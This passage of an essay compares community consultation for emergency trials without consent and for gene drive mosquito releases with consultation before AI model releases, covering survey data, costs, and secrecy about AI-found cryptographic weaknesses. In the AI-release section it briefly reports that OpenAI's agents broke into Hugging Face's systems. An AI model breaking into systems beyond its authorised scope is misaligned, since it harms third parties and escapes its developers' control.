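The Pittsburgh team began with public meetings and with two local bodies, the city's Commission on Human Relations and an advisory board on minority health. Both saw the possible benefit but asked how the team would reach the people at risk. The team then used trauma records to identify the communities most at risk, telephoned random numbers there, and surveyed patients in the trauma clinic. In Baltimore, Tisherman and a colleague talked to people in person at events in the east and west of the city. Consultation in Pittsburgh changed whom the researchers thought they had to consult, which is a good reason to start before the list of people to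 consult is final.

The treatment also affects how large the community is. In earlier trials where paramedics gave a fluid to injured patients, the community was everyone in the area the ambulance services covered. Cooling has to start at the trauma centre soon after the injury, so only people hurt nearby could enter the trial.

Researchers may identify a group from hospital records that its members don't recognise as a community. Tisherman cites a study in which almost all patients in a city emergency department identified with a community based on place or religion, and not on race or ethnicity. A young man in West Baltimore may share a risk with thousands of others without thinking that any of them can speak for him. This is workable under EFIC because the community only advises and a review board decides. The FDA says that if a particular group objects, such as a religious sect, the board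 could exclude its members from the trial, provided researchers can identify them. A gene drive release can't exclude objectors in this way, because researchers can't keep the mosquitoes away from them.

### Release site, monitoring area and general public

Gene drive researchers have not settled on one set of categories for the people whose agreement might be needed. According to *Pathway to Deployment of Gene Drive Mosquitoes as a Potential Biocontrol Tool* (2018), WHO separates "communities" living at trial sites from "third parties" who live elsewhere but take an interest. The US National Academies uses three groups: communities in or near the places of use, stakeholders with a direct professional or personal interest, and publics who have concerns but no direct connection.

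Target Malaria, a research consortium that hopes to release gene drive mosquitoes in Africa, needed an approach to community agreement that it could use in the field, so it organised a workshop with the Kenya Medical Research Institute and the Pan African Mosquito Control Association. *Proceedings of an expert workshop on community agreement for gene drive research* (Thizy, Pare Toe and colleagues, 2021) describes how the pandemic led the organisers to replace a planned three-day meeting in person with five weeks of online discussion. They chose participants from their own professional networks, aiming for balance between regions and between men and women. After a briefing on gene drives and on how Target Malaria had sought agreement so far, participants discussed representation and legitimacy, then accountability, then practical operation, and finally tried to turn their ideas into best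 practices.

This was a sensible way to get practical advice, but it is weaker evidence that anyone outside the field would accept the result. The project seeking the advice helped choose the advisers and write the guiding questions, and Thizy and colleagues don't report how many participants held each view.

Participants distinguished the general public from "relevant communities", which have tangible and immediate interests in the work or bear substantial and immediate risks from it. Researchers should seek agreement from these communities. For the general public, it may be enough to provide information through the media, hold an open dialogue and consult regional and national authorities.

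The participants also divided the relevant communities by place. Researchers deal directly with residents at the site where the mosquitoes are released. In the wider area where researchers track the insects, the participants suggested that they could work through local authorities, who would pass on information, collect reactions and perhaps broker an agreement. Someone 20 kilometres from the release site might therefore hear about the project only from a district official.

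Participants disagreed about whether people in the monitoring area are "bystanders". They took the term from the philosopher Alec Walen and used it for people who live in an area a trial may affect but neither host the research nor deal with the researchers. On this view, researchers may need less agreement from bystanders. Some participants objected that no particular person undergoes a mosquito release, so everyone is a bystander, including people at the release site. The group concluded that Walen's definition might not be directly useful, but kept the idea of different forms of agreement for the monitoring area and the release site. The review *Assessing CRISPR/Cas9 potential in SDG3 attainment* (2024) still called bystander status an unsolved theoretical problem.

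The objection seems right, and it also weakens the case for the two forms of agreement. If everyone is a bystander, researchers can't say that people in the monitoring area deserve less of a say because only people at the release site are taking part. The remaining difference is that people at the release site get the mosquitoes first and in the largest numbers, and have to put up with the researchers. For sterile males that soon die out, this is a good enough reason to treat the two areas differently. It is much less convincing for a drive that persists, because people 20 kilometres away may have the same mosquitoes a few seasons later. In that case, the extra nuisance at the release site justifies more visits there, but it hardly justifies giving everyone else less of a say.

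### Why the boundary keeps moving

At the time of the workshop, Target Malaria's gene drive mosquitoes were still in the laboratory, and nobody knew how fast they would spread outdoors. Researchers could therefore only guess which communities would be affected, and would have to revise that guess as the mosquitoes spread.

The number of people a gene drive affects rises much faster than the distance it spreads. Suppose that 100 people live on each square kilometre, in villages of 1,000. A drive that stays within 5 kilometres of the release point affects about 7,900 people, or eight villages. If it reaches 50 kilometres, it affects about 785,000 people in 785 villages. *Engagement and social acceptance in genome editing for human benefit* (Barbosa, Pare Toe and colleagues, 2021) reports that Target Malaria needed more than six months to work out an agreement process with one village in Burkina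 Faso, for sterile male mosquitoes without a drive. At half a year each, one team would need almost 400 years for 785 villages. Several teams could work at once and later villages would probably go faster, but the process clearly cannot scale to the area a drive could reach.

More distant villages may also have a different language or government, and some may agree while others refuse. Workshop participants had no mechanism for handling such disagreement and did not consider one urgent, because trials on that scale were unlikely soon. But researchers need one before the first release, however small, of a drive that can spread indefinitely, because nobody can shrink the affected area afterwards. *Pathway to Deployment* raises the possibility that most Africans are legitimate stakeholders wherever the trials begin.

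Gene drive scientists disagreed in 2025 about whose agreement a field trial needs. Lanzaro and Kormos (2025), in *Is Gene Drive Research Losing Traction?*, complained that those debating global rules were confusing small trials with large-scale use, and wanted the host country's authorities to regulate confined trials. Esvelt (2025), in a reply letter titled *Field Trials Need Genetic Localization, Not Geographic Isolation*, shared their frustration but denied that a trial of a self-propagating drive can be confined. A mosquito carrying eggs could leave in a car, or somebody might move the insects on purpose, just as people smuggled a rabbit virus into New Zealand. Since consulting everyone across the continent isn't feasible, Esvelt would begin with drives that become ten or a hundred times more common near the release site and then fade away, so that researchers need to ask only the people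 in the trial region.

In their *Response to “Field Trials Need Genetic Localization, Not Geographic Isolation”*, Lanzaro and Kormos answer that localized drives would cost too much and could not eliminate malaria across Africa. They would instead test self-propagating drives on remote oceanic islands whose mosquitoes don't mix with others. Their point about cost may well be correct, but it concerns the eventual campaign more than the first trial. Esvelt has the stronger argument about whom to ask first. But the people who agreed to a drive that fades would not have agreed to one that spreads, and the much larger question of who could agree to that would remain.

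An island can also isolate mosquitoes fairly well while its human population keeps changing. *Assessing the population genetic structure and demographic history of Anopheles gambiae* (2026) finds that mosquitoes at island sites in Uganda are more isolated than those on the mainland, though some interbreeding continues. Pare Toe, Dicko and colleagues (2022) note in *Operationalizing stakeholder engagement for gene drive research in malaria elimination in Africa* that many residents of the Lake Victoria islands where Target Malaria works are migrant fishermen who come from various places and stay only for a while. Some may arrive after a village has already agreed, and some may carry mosquitoes to the mainland in their boats when they leave.

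### Who speaks for a village

Even when a community's boundary is fixed, someone has to agree or refuse on everyone else's behalf. In many of the places where Target Malaria works, that person is a male elder from the dominant ethnic group. Pare Toe and colleagues describe villages in Burkina Faso where the founders' descendants hold the customary rights to land and dominate the official positions of power. Later settlers, who may speak another language, take part in village life but have no place in the chiefdom. Women in the project's West African villages are often left out too.

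A research team that seeks agreement only from the chief respects local custom but may leave out half the village, while a team that bypasses the chief imposes its own idea of how the village should decide. Target Malaria tried to avoid both problems. Its researchers studied how each village made decisions, checked their findings with a sample of residents, and asked people outside the chiefdom whether they accepted the process. In Burkina Faso, women and young people gained seats on the committee that monitored the project. Some women had too much housework to attend the main meetings or did not want to speak in front of men, so the team held separate activities for them, including quiz games that the women had suggested.

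These are real improvements, and the chiefs apparently supported them. But members of Target Malaria's own engagement team designed and analysed the Burkina Faso study, and project members wrote the published account. A settler who thought the arrangement unfair would have been complaining to the people who needed the village's agreement. A seat on a committee that monitors the project also doesn't give anyone a vote on whether it should happen. The workshop's advice was to settle the procedure with residents in advance, including how opponents can object, so that people who dislike the outcome may at least accept how the village reached it. This is good advice, but a researcher still has to decide whom to invite to that discussion.

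Before the 2019 release in Burkina Faso, several outside civil society organisations, including the technology watchdog ETC Group, questioned whether the village's decision-making committee was legitimate and whether its members knew enough. Target Malaria went back to the village. Barbosa and colleagues, some of whom worked on the project, report that residents confirmed their agreement to the team, the national biosafety agency and journalists. The release went ahead on 1 July.

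The campaigners had no right to answer for the village, but they could still ask whether the committee represented it, since a claim about who agreed can be false no matter who challenges it. For sterile males, it therefore seems reasonable to give outside groups a right to information and a reply, but no vote. A spreading drive would directly affect many people outside the village. A farmers' group across the border might then be speaking for some of them, and the researchers could no longer dismiss it as a foreign lobby.

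It is hard to say where this widening should stop. Steel (2026), in *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?*, considers a French trial of an antibiotic to prevent sexually transmitted infections in gay men. Other gay men have an interest in the trial because it could change how infections and drug resistance spread among them. So does everyone in France who is sexually active, since sexual networks overlap. If "affected community" is taken literally, it might include nearly every living and future person. Steel concludes that democratic states are the best available representatives of so many people, and that researchers who follow the laws of such a state usually have the community's permission already.

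That argument seriously challenges the idea that a village must agree separately. Steel allows exceptions where a state fails to represent a group at all, but wants them to be narrow, since every government represents some of its people badly. Burkina Faso had an elected government during the 2019 release but has had military rulers since 2022, so the argument applies much better to the release than it would to anything the project did there later.

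### A map for one AI release

OpenAI's general release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 affected at least six overlapping groups. A nurse in Nairobi could belong to three or four of them.

| Group | What the release may mean for them | Can OpenAI reach them? | Who could speak for them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | A more capable tool, with errors they may not notice | Yes, through their accounts | Large customers for themselves; almost nobody for the rest |
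| Non-users exposed to misuse | Lost money, records or medical care after an attack | Not as individuals | Patient and consumer groups, elected governments |
| Workers | Employers may change or cut their jobs | Mainly through employers | Unions and works councils, where they exist |
| Operators of critical systems | Help in finding flaws, and attackers with the same help | Large ones easily, small clinics much less so | Industry bodies and national cyber agencies |
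| Residents near data centres | Noise, and pressure on power and water supplies | Yes, by address | Local councils and residents' groups |
| People in other countries | Any of the above | Unevenly, often only through governments | Their governments, if these represent them and OpenAI listens |

The residents near a data centre most resemble a village. They live in one place, have a council, and can object to a building before it goes up. But a data centre runs many models, so they have no obvious way to accept the building but refuse Astra. Their agreement would also cover only noise, water and power, and could not authorise a risk to a hospital a thousand kilometres away.

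A workplace is another fairly clear community. A union can negotiate over whether an employer uses Astra to replace staff, and it represents the people whose jobs are at stake. It is much harder to find anyone who speaks for freelancers, or for workers whose employer loses business to a rival that uses the model.

OpenAI can contact its users most easily, so it may be tempted to consult them in place of the public. Like the founders' families in a Burkina Faso village, users are visible, organised around the project, and likely to gain from it. A developer that consulted only users and large companies might sincerely believe it had heard from the community without having heard from the people with the least to gain.

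For non-users, the FDA's search through hospital records is probably a better model than the workshop's zones. A developer could examine the last 100 known AI-assisted attacks, tabulate the victims by sector, size and country, and consult the kinds of organisation that appear most often. If small clinics topped the list, meeting with the largest banks would not be enough. The method is less reliable for AI than for trauma because the pattern of gunshot wounds in a city changes slowly, while attackers pick new targets when a new model makes them vulnerable. Many victims also never find out whether the attacker used AI, so they would be missing from the list.

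Zones on a map work for mosquitoes because the insects start in one place and take time to travel. People near the release point face them first, and researchers have some chance to warn the next village. A cyberattack that uses an AI model can hit a clinic on another continent on the day of the model's release, with no earlier attacks on nearby clinics to serve as a warning. People harmed by the same model have no chief, shared meeting place or common language.

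Governments can speak for many of these people, as Steel proposes, but an American law can't give OpenAI permission on behalf of a patient in Kenya. A British government institute tested Astra, but a country without such an institute has to rely on what OpenAI and other governments choose to tell it.

Esvelt proposes changing a technology so that it affects only the people who can be asked for their agreement. A rough equivalent in AI is to restrict a model to consenting organisations and their own systems. Those organisations' patients and customers would still be affected, but the list of affected people would be far shorter and somebody could write it down. With an open-weight release, the developer cannot know who will use the model or against whom. Restricting access also works only if the model stays where the developer puts it. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into the systems of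 Hugging Face, which nobody had listed as a participant.

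## Informing and consulting people before the start

Once researchers know whom to approach, they have to give those people enough information to form an opinion, and hear it before the plan is final. The rule for emergency trials treats these as separate tasks. Public disclosure is one-way publicity about a trial, meant to reach as many people as possible. Community consultation is a two-way discussion with far fewer people, from the communities the patients will come from. Neither amounts to consent, and the FDA rejects the idea that a community's leaders can consent for its members. It treats consultation as a chance for people like the future patients to comment before the review board decides.

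The RSI trial of ketamine and etomidate is a good example because Lewis and colleagues published what its researchers did, how long it took and what it cost. Six hospitals in five parts of the United States enrolled the trial's 2,365 patients between April 2022 and August 2025.

### How the RSI trial informed and consulted people

The researchers started planning in 2020 by holding two panels, one with clinicians and one with patients and other members of the community. A panel of this type has 8 to 12 members with first-hand experience of a condition, who are paid as experts to advise the researchers for two hours. Patients and relatives recommended social media over television and radio, and suggested working with local clinics, including faith-based ones, and with patients' support networks.

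Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, which coordinated the trial, then wrote a template in consultation with the review board. Each hospital had to carry out at least four consultation activities and at least four kinds of publicity. Some were compulsory, such as a trial website, and the hospital chose the rest from a list that included town halls, flyers and radio advertisements. Lewis and colleagues describe face-to-face surveys as compulsory in one part of their paper and optional in another, but every hospital did them.

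Next, each hospital turned the template into a local plan. Some had little experience with this work, so Vanderbilt lent them a specialist who helped them find groups to invite and coached their doctors on presenting a sensitive subject.

Vanderbilt ran its consultation and publicity from February 2021 to January 2022, and the other five hospitals ran theirs from September 2023 to June 2024. Staff surveyed 789 patients and relatives in waiting rooms, and 92 per cent either accepted the lack of consent or were indifferent to it. The hospitals also invited more than 200 local groups to small panels and town halls. Nine panels drew 82 people, and nine town halls drew 156. At one town hall, a survivor of an emergency intubation who was a full voting member of the trial's steering committee helped to explain what critical illness is like. One panel was for Black and African American residents,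 who told the researchers to work at earning trust because of past abuses in medical research. Another participant was shocked to learn that doctors had more than one drug to choose from.

All six hospitals bought advertisements on Facebook or Instagram. The advertisements said that patients would enter the trial without consent and explained how to request an opt-out bracelet. All six hospitals also issued press releases, which led to two newspaper articles and one television segment.

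Finally, the hospitals reported to the review boards what they had done and heard, and the details went into a public FDA file. The FDA encourages board members to attend consultation meetings so that they don't have to rely on the researchers' summary, and warns that low attendance does not mean there are no objections. The review board at UTHSCSA, a university health centre in San Antonio, Texas, first gives a trial "approval in principle", and is likely to give full approval if consultation shows a positive consensus. This order is sensible because the board can still refuse after hearing from the public, although a board that has approved a trial in principle may find it awkward to refuse it later.

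### What the money paid for

The work cost about $112,931 in total, or $18,822 per hospital, and took 139 staff hours per hospital. The cost per enrolled patient was about $48, excluding the considerable time spent by the coordinating centre's staff. The figures are rough because staff estimated their hours afterwards. Earlier EFIC trials had reported total costs of $50,000 to $60,000 per site.

| | Consultation | Public disclosure |
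|---|---|---|
| People reached | About 1,027, in surveys, panels and town halls | About 1.2 million advertisement views |
| Staff time at the six hospitals | 651 hours | 182 hours |
| Cost | $83,080 | $29,851, including $8,291 for advertisements |
| Cost per person or view | About $81 | About 2.5 cents |

Hearing one person's opinion therefore cost roughly 3,000 times as much as one advertisement view. A sponsor who wants an impressive number will naturally buy views, but views are weak evidence of what anyone understood. At one hospital, 194,389 people saw the English advertisement over eight days and 136 of them, or 0.07 per cent, clicked on it. The best result was 8,000 clicks from 176,100 viewers over two months, or 4.5 per cent. People who didn't click may still have read that the trial would enrol patients without consent, but a view count can't show whether they did. The FDA wants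 researchers to be able to reasonably assume that the wider community knows about a trial and its risks, and 1.2 million views alone probably can't justify that assumption.

*Community Consultation for Planned Emergent Use Research*, by Smischney, Pannu and colleagues (2018), reports that nobody came to the first public meeting about a similar trial at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota. The researchers made a nine-minute video instead, which had 481 views by the time they published.

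Talking to people usually works better than surveying them. Smischney and colleagues cite a study at several hospitals by Dickert and colleagues, which compared interactive methods, such as focus groups, with surveys. People who had taken part in discussions understood and remembered the study better and were more willing to join it, but they remembered less about its risks. Perhaps a friendly doctor answering questions reassures people more than a questionnaire does. Anyone who runs a consultation should check what people remember about the risks as well as whether they approve.

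### Whether the feedback changed anything

The exact effect of consultation on the RSI trial is unknown. Lewis and colleagues write that the coordinating centre acted on many recommendations, but it did not track how many changes it made, what kind they were or who prompted them. The changes they describe concern documents for patients, how staff explained the trial, and staff training. There may have been little else to change, since the trial compared two drugs that doctors already used every day.

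The missing record is still a serious gap, because an outsider can't tell whether the researchers rejected an objection for a good reason, overlooked it or never heard one. The count of 1,027 participants and the number of hours don't show how much, if at all, the consultation changed the trial. The FDA recommends that publicity before a trial cover the concerns people raised and any changes that followed. A simple log would be enough, listing each objection, who raised it, what the researchers answered and what they changed. It would have to include rejected objections, because a list of only accepted suggestions would make any process look responsive.

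The Mayo Clinic researchers consulted far fewer people, but Smischney and colleagues give a clearer account of how the consultation affected the trial. The researchers held four focus groups with a total of 27 participants, who said, unprompted, that patients who later objected should be able to have their data removed. The local review board also wanted this, but it conflicted with the FDA's requirements. Removing data could also distort the results if patients who had done badly were more likely to ask for it. As a compromise, patients could keep later procedures out of the study but could not withdraw data that the researchers had already collected.

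### Matching consultation to risk

The FDA sets no minimum number of meetings or participants. It expects extensive consultation when researchers compare a new treatment with a placebo, and accepts less when they compare treatments that doctors know well. Doctors have used both ketamine and etomidate for decades, so the RSI researchers planned a cheaper consultation than they might have for an experimental drug.

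This rule makes sense because consultation takes money and staff time that could go into research, and some experts think its cost and complexity have slowed emergency trials. It also takes time from people who may be ill or worried about a relative. If every trial needed the fullest possible consultation, researchers would probably run fewer useful trials or treat consultation as a formality.

The rule "match the depth to the risk" is hard to apply consistently, though, and gives little guidance until somebody defines depth. The Mayo Clinic researchers consulted 27 people about a trial they described as carrying a higher risk of death, while the RSI researchers consulted roughly a thousand about a trial that added little or no risk. The comparison is a little unfair, since the Mayo trial involved one medical centre and researchers learn more from a long discussion than from a short survey.

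The rule would require almost nothing of an AI developer fixing a minor fault in an existing model, but a great deal of one releasing a model rated "Critical" for cyber capability. The lighter process in the RSI trial was justified mainly by decades of prior use, which a new model lacks. A new model also puts far more people at risk, so even a small risk to each could justify a broad consultation.

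If the amount of consultation depends on the risk, someone has to judge the risk first. In an emergency trial, a review board decides whether the consultation plan is adequate. An AI developer that rates its own models would in effect decide how much consultation it owed. Developers don't always play down their own risks, as OpenAI showed by rating GPT-6 Astra "Critical", but they would have a strong reason to avoid that rating if it triggered months of public consultation. An outside body should therefore set or check the rating.

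Consulting 1,000 communities at the RSI trial's prices would cost about $19 million, which would not be much of an obstacle for a large developer. Time is a bigger problem. The five later hospitals needed nine months even though they worked in parallel, whereas OpenAI released Astra less than a month after its first warning.

One way around this is to consult people about a capability before any model has it. A panel of hospital managers could discuss who should have access to a model that can break into well-defended networks, whichever company builds one first. Their answers would be less informed than opinions about a real model, and the developer would have to consult them again if the model differed from what they had discussed. Even so, this seems much better than rushing a consultation in the last few weeks before a launch.

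### What AI developers publish before a release

Developers already disclose a fair amount, but mostly without giving the public a way to respond. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic (the developer of the Claude models) and more than 100 other companies published an open letter warning organisations that they had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that the letter predicted a wave of threats to hospitals, water treatment plants and other critical infrastructure. Some of the companies that signed it were also building the models that made this preparation necessary. The warning was useful to hospitals with enough staff to act on it, but a hospital manager who thought the developers should slow down had no review board to tell. The public also had little time to respond to Astra, whose release began two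 days after OpenAI announced the "Critical" rating.

Developers also publish system cards, technical documents that describe how they tested a model, what dangerous things it could do and how well its safeguards worked. Some publish risk reports too, which assess the danger from their models more broadly. These documents are valuable to independent researchers, regulators and the security teams of large companies, who can question the methods and compare one model with another. They can learn something, for example, from how much more often Astra refused forbidden cyber requests than an older model did. The documents are much less useful to the manager of a small clinic, who needs to know whether attacks on clinics are likely to increase, which software to replace first and whom to call for help.

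The FDA's list of what researchers should tell a community could be adapted for these readers.

| What the FDA recommends telling people | A possible equivalent for an AI release |
|---|---|
| What the researchers will do, for how long, and which procedures are experimental | Who will get the model and when, and which of its abilities are new |
| Other available treatments, with their risks and benefits | What would happen if the developer gave access only to defenders, or waited |
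| A balanced account of risks and expected benefits | Likely effects on hospitals, banks and their customers, in plain language |
| That most patients will not give consent, and why | That the developer will not ask most of the people at risk, and why |
| Concerns that people raised, and any changes made | Each main objection, with the developer's answer and any change |
| Whom to contact | A person who can answer questions before the decision is final |

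Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic would find some of this awkward to write because a release announcement is also an advertisement. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) notes that both companies were approaching a sale of shares and had to convince investors that their businesses were sound and governments that their models were not too dangerous. Emergency researchers face similar temptations, so US rules forbid them from promoting an experimental treatment as safe or effective. The FDA also advises them to show publicity material to the review board before publishing it, partly to check that ordinary people can understand it. AI developers could likewise show their announcements to an outside panel that included some clinic managers.

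### Information too dangerous to publish

Fuller disclosure can sometimes create a risk. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private and proves who sent it. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers, but withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

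The companies were not asking for permission to do anything. But a developer consulting the public about releasing a model that can find such weaknesses would have to discuss what these companies kept secret.

There is a strong case for keeping the methods secret. A published attack is available to criminals at once, while defenders need months or years to replace the cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI don't expect to finish moving their systems to the newer standards until the first half of 2027, even after bringing the work forward from several years out. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that intelligence officials feared China could steal the research. People also don't need to know how an attack works to protect themselves. A patient can consent to etomidate without knowing how to manufacture it, and a bank can switch to safer cryptography without seeing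 the proof that its old system is weak.

Secrecy about which systems are affected is harder to defend. Neither the joint statement nor the one from the US standards agency, NIST, names the algorithms, as the security specialist Soghoian (2026) points out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. Naming them would show attackers where to look, but without the names, a hospital can't tell which of its systems to replace first. Information also leaked unevenly. The head of the internet company Cloudflare said that his firm had received a briefing, and he advised people to assume that both main kinds of cryptography used on the web were affected. The software developer Filippo Valsorda inferred a likely target from the wording of official guidance. Attackers can do the same, so after a few days the silence may have hurt small organisations more than skilled criminals.

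The warnings also confused people. On 2 December, US agencies said that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat", while the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer cryptography (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). These messages are compatible, since a distant danger can still take years to prepare for. But *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how serious the threat was, and that the price of Bitcoin plunged. Soghoian worries that panic will lead organisations to rush upgrades and break important systems. A plain statement of who should act, and by when, would have revealed little to attackers.

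Withholding a method also prevents outsiders from checking it. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described two earlier attacks in detail, because neither affected any system in use. One was on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. A blog post from that month, *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), explains that a complete attack like this is extremely easy to verify, since anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the secret keys. If the target were in use, anyone could also use that code to attack it, so the more serious a discovery is, the less the public can check it.

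People must then trust an intermediary, here the US government and above all the NSA. The agency has rare expertise, but its work includes breaking codes, so it could benefit from a weakness that stays unrepaired. Soghoian writes that many cryptographers regard it as a malicious actor, and that those who know the details are, as he understands it, sworn to secrecy. In the agency's favour, VandeHei reports that it warned the public sooner than even the companies had expected. He also reports that officials have rejected or pulled back several unreleased models in what resembles "a secret regulatory regime", which he considers smart, proactive governance. This may well have made people safer, but outsiders cannot judge whether the officials stopped the right models.

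The public couldn't find out whether the government had tried to stop the research. VandeHei wrote that the administration had asked the companies to pause it, but two days later the NSA disputed reports of such a request, according to Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argues for caution in publishing dangerous discoveries but against slowing the research itself, because adversaries may make the same discoveries anyway. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, adds that confidence in cryptography comes from open scrutiny. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the point about scrutiny doesn't depend on that, and it implies that secrecy should be temporary.

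Emergency trials rely on an intermediary too, since most people will never meet the review board that protects them. But the board has to document its findings, and the eCFR rule requires researchers to publish the results after the trial. The joint statement gives no date or condition for publishing what it withholds. The companies could promise to release their methods once the most important systems have moved to safer cryptography. They should also release the dates of the discoveries, so that outsiders can judge whether anyone delayed a warning. In the meantime, Soghoian wants independent cryptographers to be briefed and free to talk, and wants NIST rather than the NSA to speak for the government. Some of the outside evaluators who now work inside AI companies could play a similar role. An expert who has seen the evidence and is independent of the companies and the NSA could confirm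 the size of the risk without explaining how to exploit it.

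## Measuring what the public accepts

Research teams that consult a community before an emergency trial usually tell their review board what percentage of people said yes. Feldman and colleagues gathered these percentages from almost 16,000 pages of FDA files. By October 2017, the agency had received material from 41 EFIC trials. The material from 27 of them included surveys, which covered 42,448 people in the United States and Canada.

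Some teams dialled random telephone numbers in the area around the hospital. The others used convenience samples, meaning whoever they could reach, for instance at meetings or community fairs. The teams asked four kinds of question, and support depended heavily on which kind they asked.

| Question | People who answered | Approved | Rejected | Approved in random samples | Approved in convenience samples |
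|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is research without consent acceptable in principle? | 16,995 | 58.4% | 24.8% | 68.2% | 53.8% |
| Could this trial enrol a member of your family? | 6,428 | 68.6% | 21.4% | 73.3% | 65.9% |
| Could this trial enrol you? | 34,671 | 73.0% | 15.7% | 70.0% | 74.9% |
| Could this trial take place in your community? | 14,267 | 86.5% | 7.7% | 80.6% | 89.9% |

A team defending its trial could quote 86.5 per cent from the files and a critic could quote 58.4, and both would be accurate. The files also have gaps. The FDA requires teams to submit evidence of publicity but not of consultation, and one trial published 2,079 survey responses that are not in the agency's files. The trials that did submit surveys submitted between 6 and 7,453 each.

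Oddly, people accept a trial in their own town more readily than the principle behind it. *Clinical research without consent in adults in the emergency setting* (Lecouturier, Rodgers and colleagues, 2008) had already reported a similar pattern. In most of the surveys it reviewed, about half the respondents rejected research without consent in general, but a higher share would take part themselves. Like a question about a local trial, a question about the principle asks people to judge for others, as Feldman and colleagues point out, yet it got the least support of all. This counts against the theory that people accept local trials because they don't like to refuse a treatment on behalf of neighbours who might want it. Perhaps people think mainly of the missing consent unless the question is about a real trial, which makes them picture a dying patient and a possible treatment.

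### What moves the number

The teams put the four questions to different people about different trials, so the 28-point spread between the lowest and highest figures is not purely an effect of wording. The sampling method matters too. The gap between the principle and the community question was 12 points in the random samples and 36 in the convenience samples. Some people in the convenience samples had heard a long explanation at a small meeting and others a short one at a crowded fair, so it is hard to know what their answers have in common.

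Even questions of the same kind were worded differently. Some teams asked whether people would "want" to be in the study, others whether they would "be willing" or would "be okay with being included". Someone may be okay with being included without wanting to be. The wording often differed between hospitals in the same trial.

The treatment of undecided people also changes the result. Feldman and colleagues kept them separate, and they made up 16.8 per cent of the answers on the principle. Leaving them out raises approval of the principle from 58.4 to 70.2 per cent, and counting them as accepting raises it to 75.2 per cent. The 92 per cent that Lewis and colleagues reported for the RSI trial included indifferent people, so it isn't comparable with any of the approval figures in the table.

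Some of the variation reflects real differences between proposals. Lecouturier and colleagues describe a survey about an experimental drug for cardiac arrest. Among patients at a geriatric clinic, support for giving the drug without consent fell from 67 to 48 per cent if it was given as part of a randomised trial rather than simply by a doctor. Among emergency patients, support fell from 83 to 70 per cent. These patients may have disliked leaving their treatment to chance, although a trial has more oversight than a doctor acting alone and would arguably have protected them better.

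Reviews of multiple surveys also find that acceptance varies widely. Fehr, Pentz and Dickert (2015), in *Learning From Experience*, reviewed nine studies, in which between 45 and 93 per cent of people would accept enrolment for themselves. Most results fell between 64 and 80 per cent, and acceptance was higher in meetings than in surveys. *Trials using deferred consent in the emergency setting* covers studies in which researchers enrol patients first and ask permission afterwards. Even in the studies with favourable results, acceptance ranged from 50 to 95.6 per cent, which the review suggests may be partly due to how the question was framed.

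Even careful sampling leaves some uncertainty about what the public accepts. Bentzer, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *Attitudes Towards Clinical Research in Acute Illness*, surveyed 2,086 Swedes who matched the adult population in age, sex and education. Asked about an emergency with no time to consult a relative, 82 per cent said they would definitely or probably take part in research. The result barely changed between 2020 and 2023. But half of the people invited did not complete the survey, and people who distrust researchers may be less likely to respond.

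### No official pass mark

The FDA has never specified how much public support an emergency trial needs, or how much weight a review board should give to surveys. The board at UTHSCSA uses the phrase "positive consensus", which leaves open whether 60 per cent support would be enough. Campaigners who want a ban on superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" leave the same question open.

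There is good reason not to set a required level of public support. The FDA wants consultation to show respect for the people affected, raise concerns about the community as a whole, and give the review board useful advice before it decides. A vote would serve these aims badly. One resident who spots a real danger should be able to change a trial that everyone else likes, and a board may reasonably give less weight to an objection based on a misunderstanding.

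A simple pass mark would also be easy to get around. If the FDA required 70 per cent approval, the questions about oneself and one's community would pass in Feldman and colleagues' data, while those about family and the principle would fail. If the researchers left out undecided respondents, all four would pass. A pass mark therefore means little unless the regulator also specifies the question, the sampling method and how to count undecided answers.

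Feldman and colleagues want the FDA to endorse standard questions, which would let boards notice a trial with unusually low support. The range that Fehr and colleagues found could serve the same purpose, although they warn against relying on it too much. A typical level of support isn't necessarily acceptable, since at 64 per cent more than a third of people have not said yes. People who support a trial may still not regard consultation as a replacement for their own consent. In one American survey that Lecouturier and colleagues describe, only 45 per cent of emergency patients and visitors thought consulting and notifying the community was a reasonable substitute.

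Without a threshold, though, no result clearly counts as a failure to win public support. It might work better to set a level of support below which the board must explain in writing why it is approving the trial anyway. The board would still make the decision, but a bad result would be harder to ignore.

### The people surveyed and the people enrolled

The surveys often under-represented the people most likely to become patients. Black Americans made up 16.7 per cent of US respondents but 29.3 per cent of the patients at US sites, where researchers had recorded race. Men made up 42.9 per cent of respondents and 65.6 per cent of patients.

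Random dialling gave a sample that was 13.7 per cent Black, very close to the 13.4 per cent in the US population. Matching the general population was the wrong target, because the patients in these trials don't resemble it. Many teams also approached Black community groups directly, yet Black people made up only 17.5 per cent of convenience samples.

Researchers can correct for under-represented groups by weighting, which means counting those groups' answers more heavily. No team weighted by race. Some weighted by sex, but to match the general population rather than likely patients.

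An example with invented approval rates shows how much difference weighting by race could make. Suppose that 55 per cent of Black respondents approve of a trial and 75 per cent of everyone else does. With the racial mix of the people surveyed, overall approval is:

0.167 × 55 + 0.833 × 75 ≈ 71.7 per cent

With the racial mix of the patients enrolled, it is:

0.293 × 55 + 0.707 × 75 ≈ 69.1 per cent

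The correction lowers approval by about 2.5 points, whereas the choice of question moved it by 28. Even if the two groups differed by 50 points instead of 20, the correction would be only 6.3 points. Careful weighting therefore doesn't make up for choosing the question that yields the highest approval.

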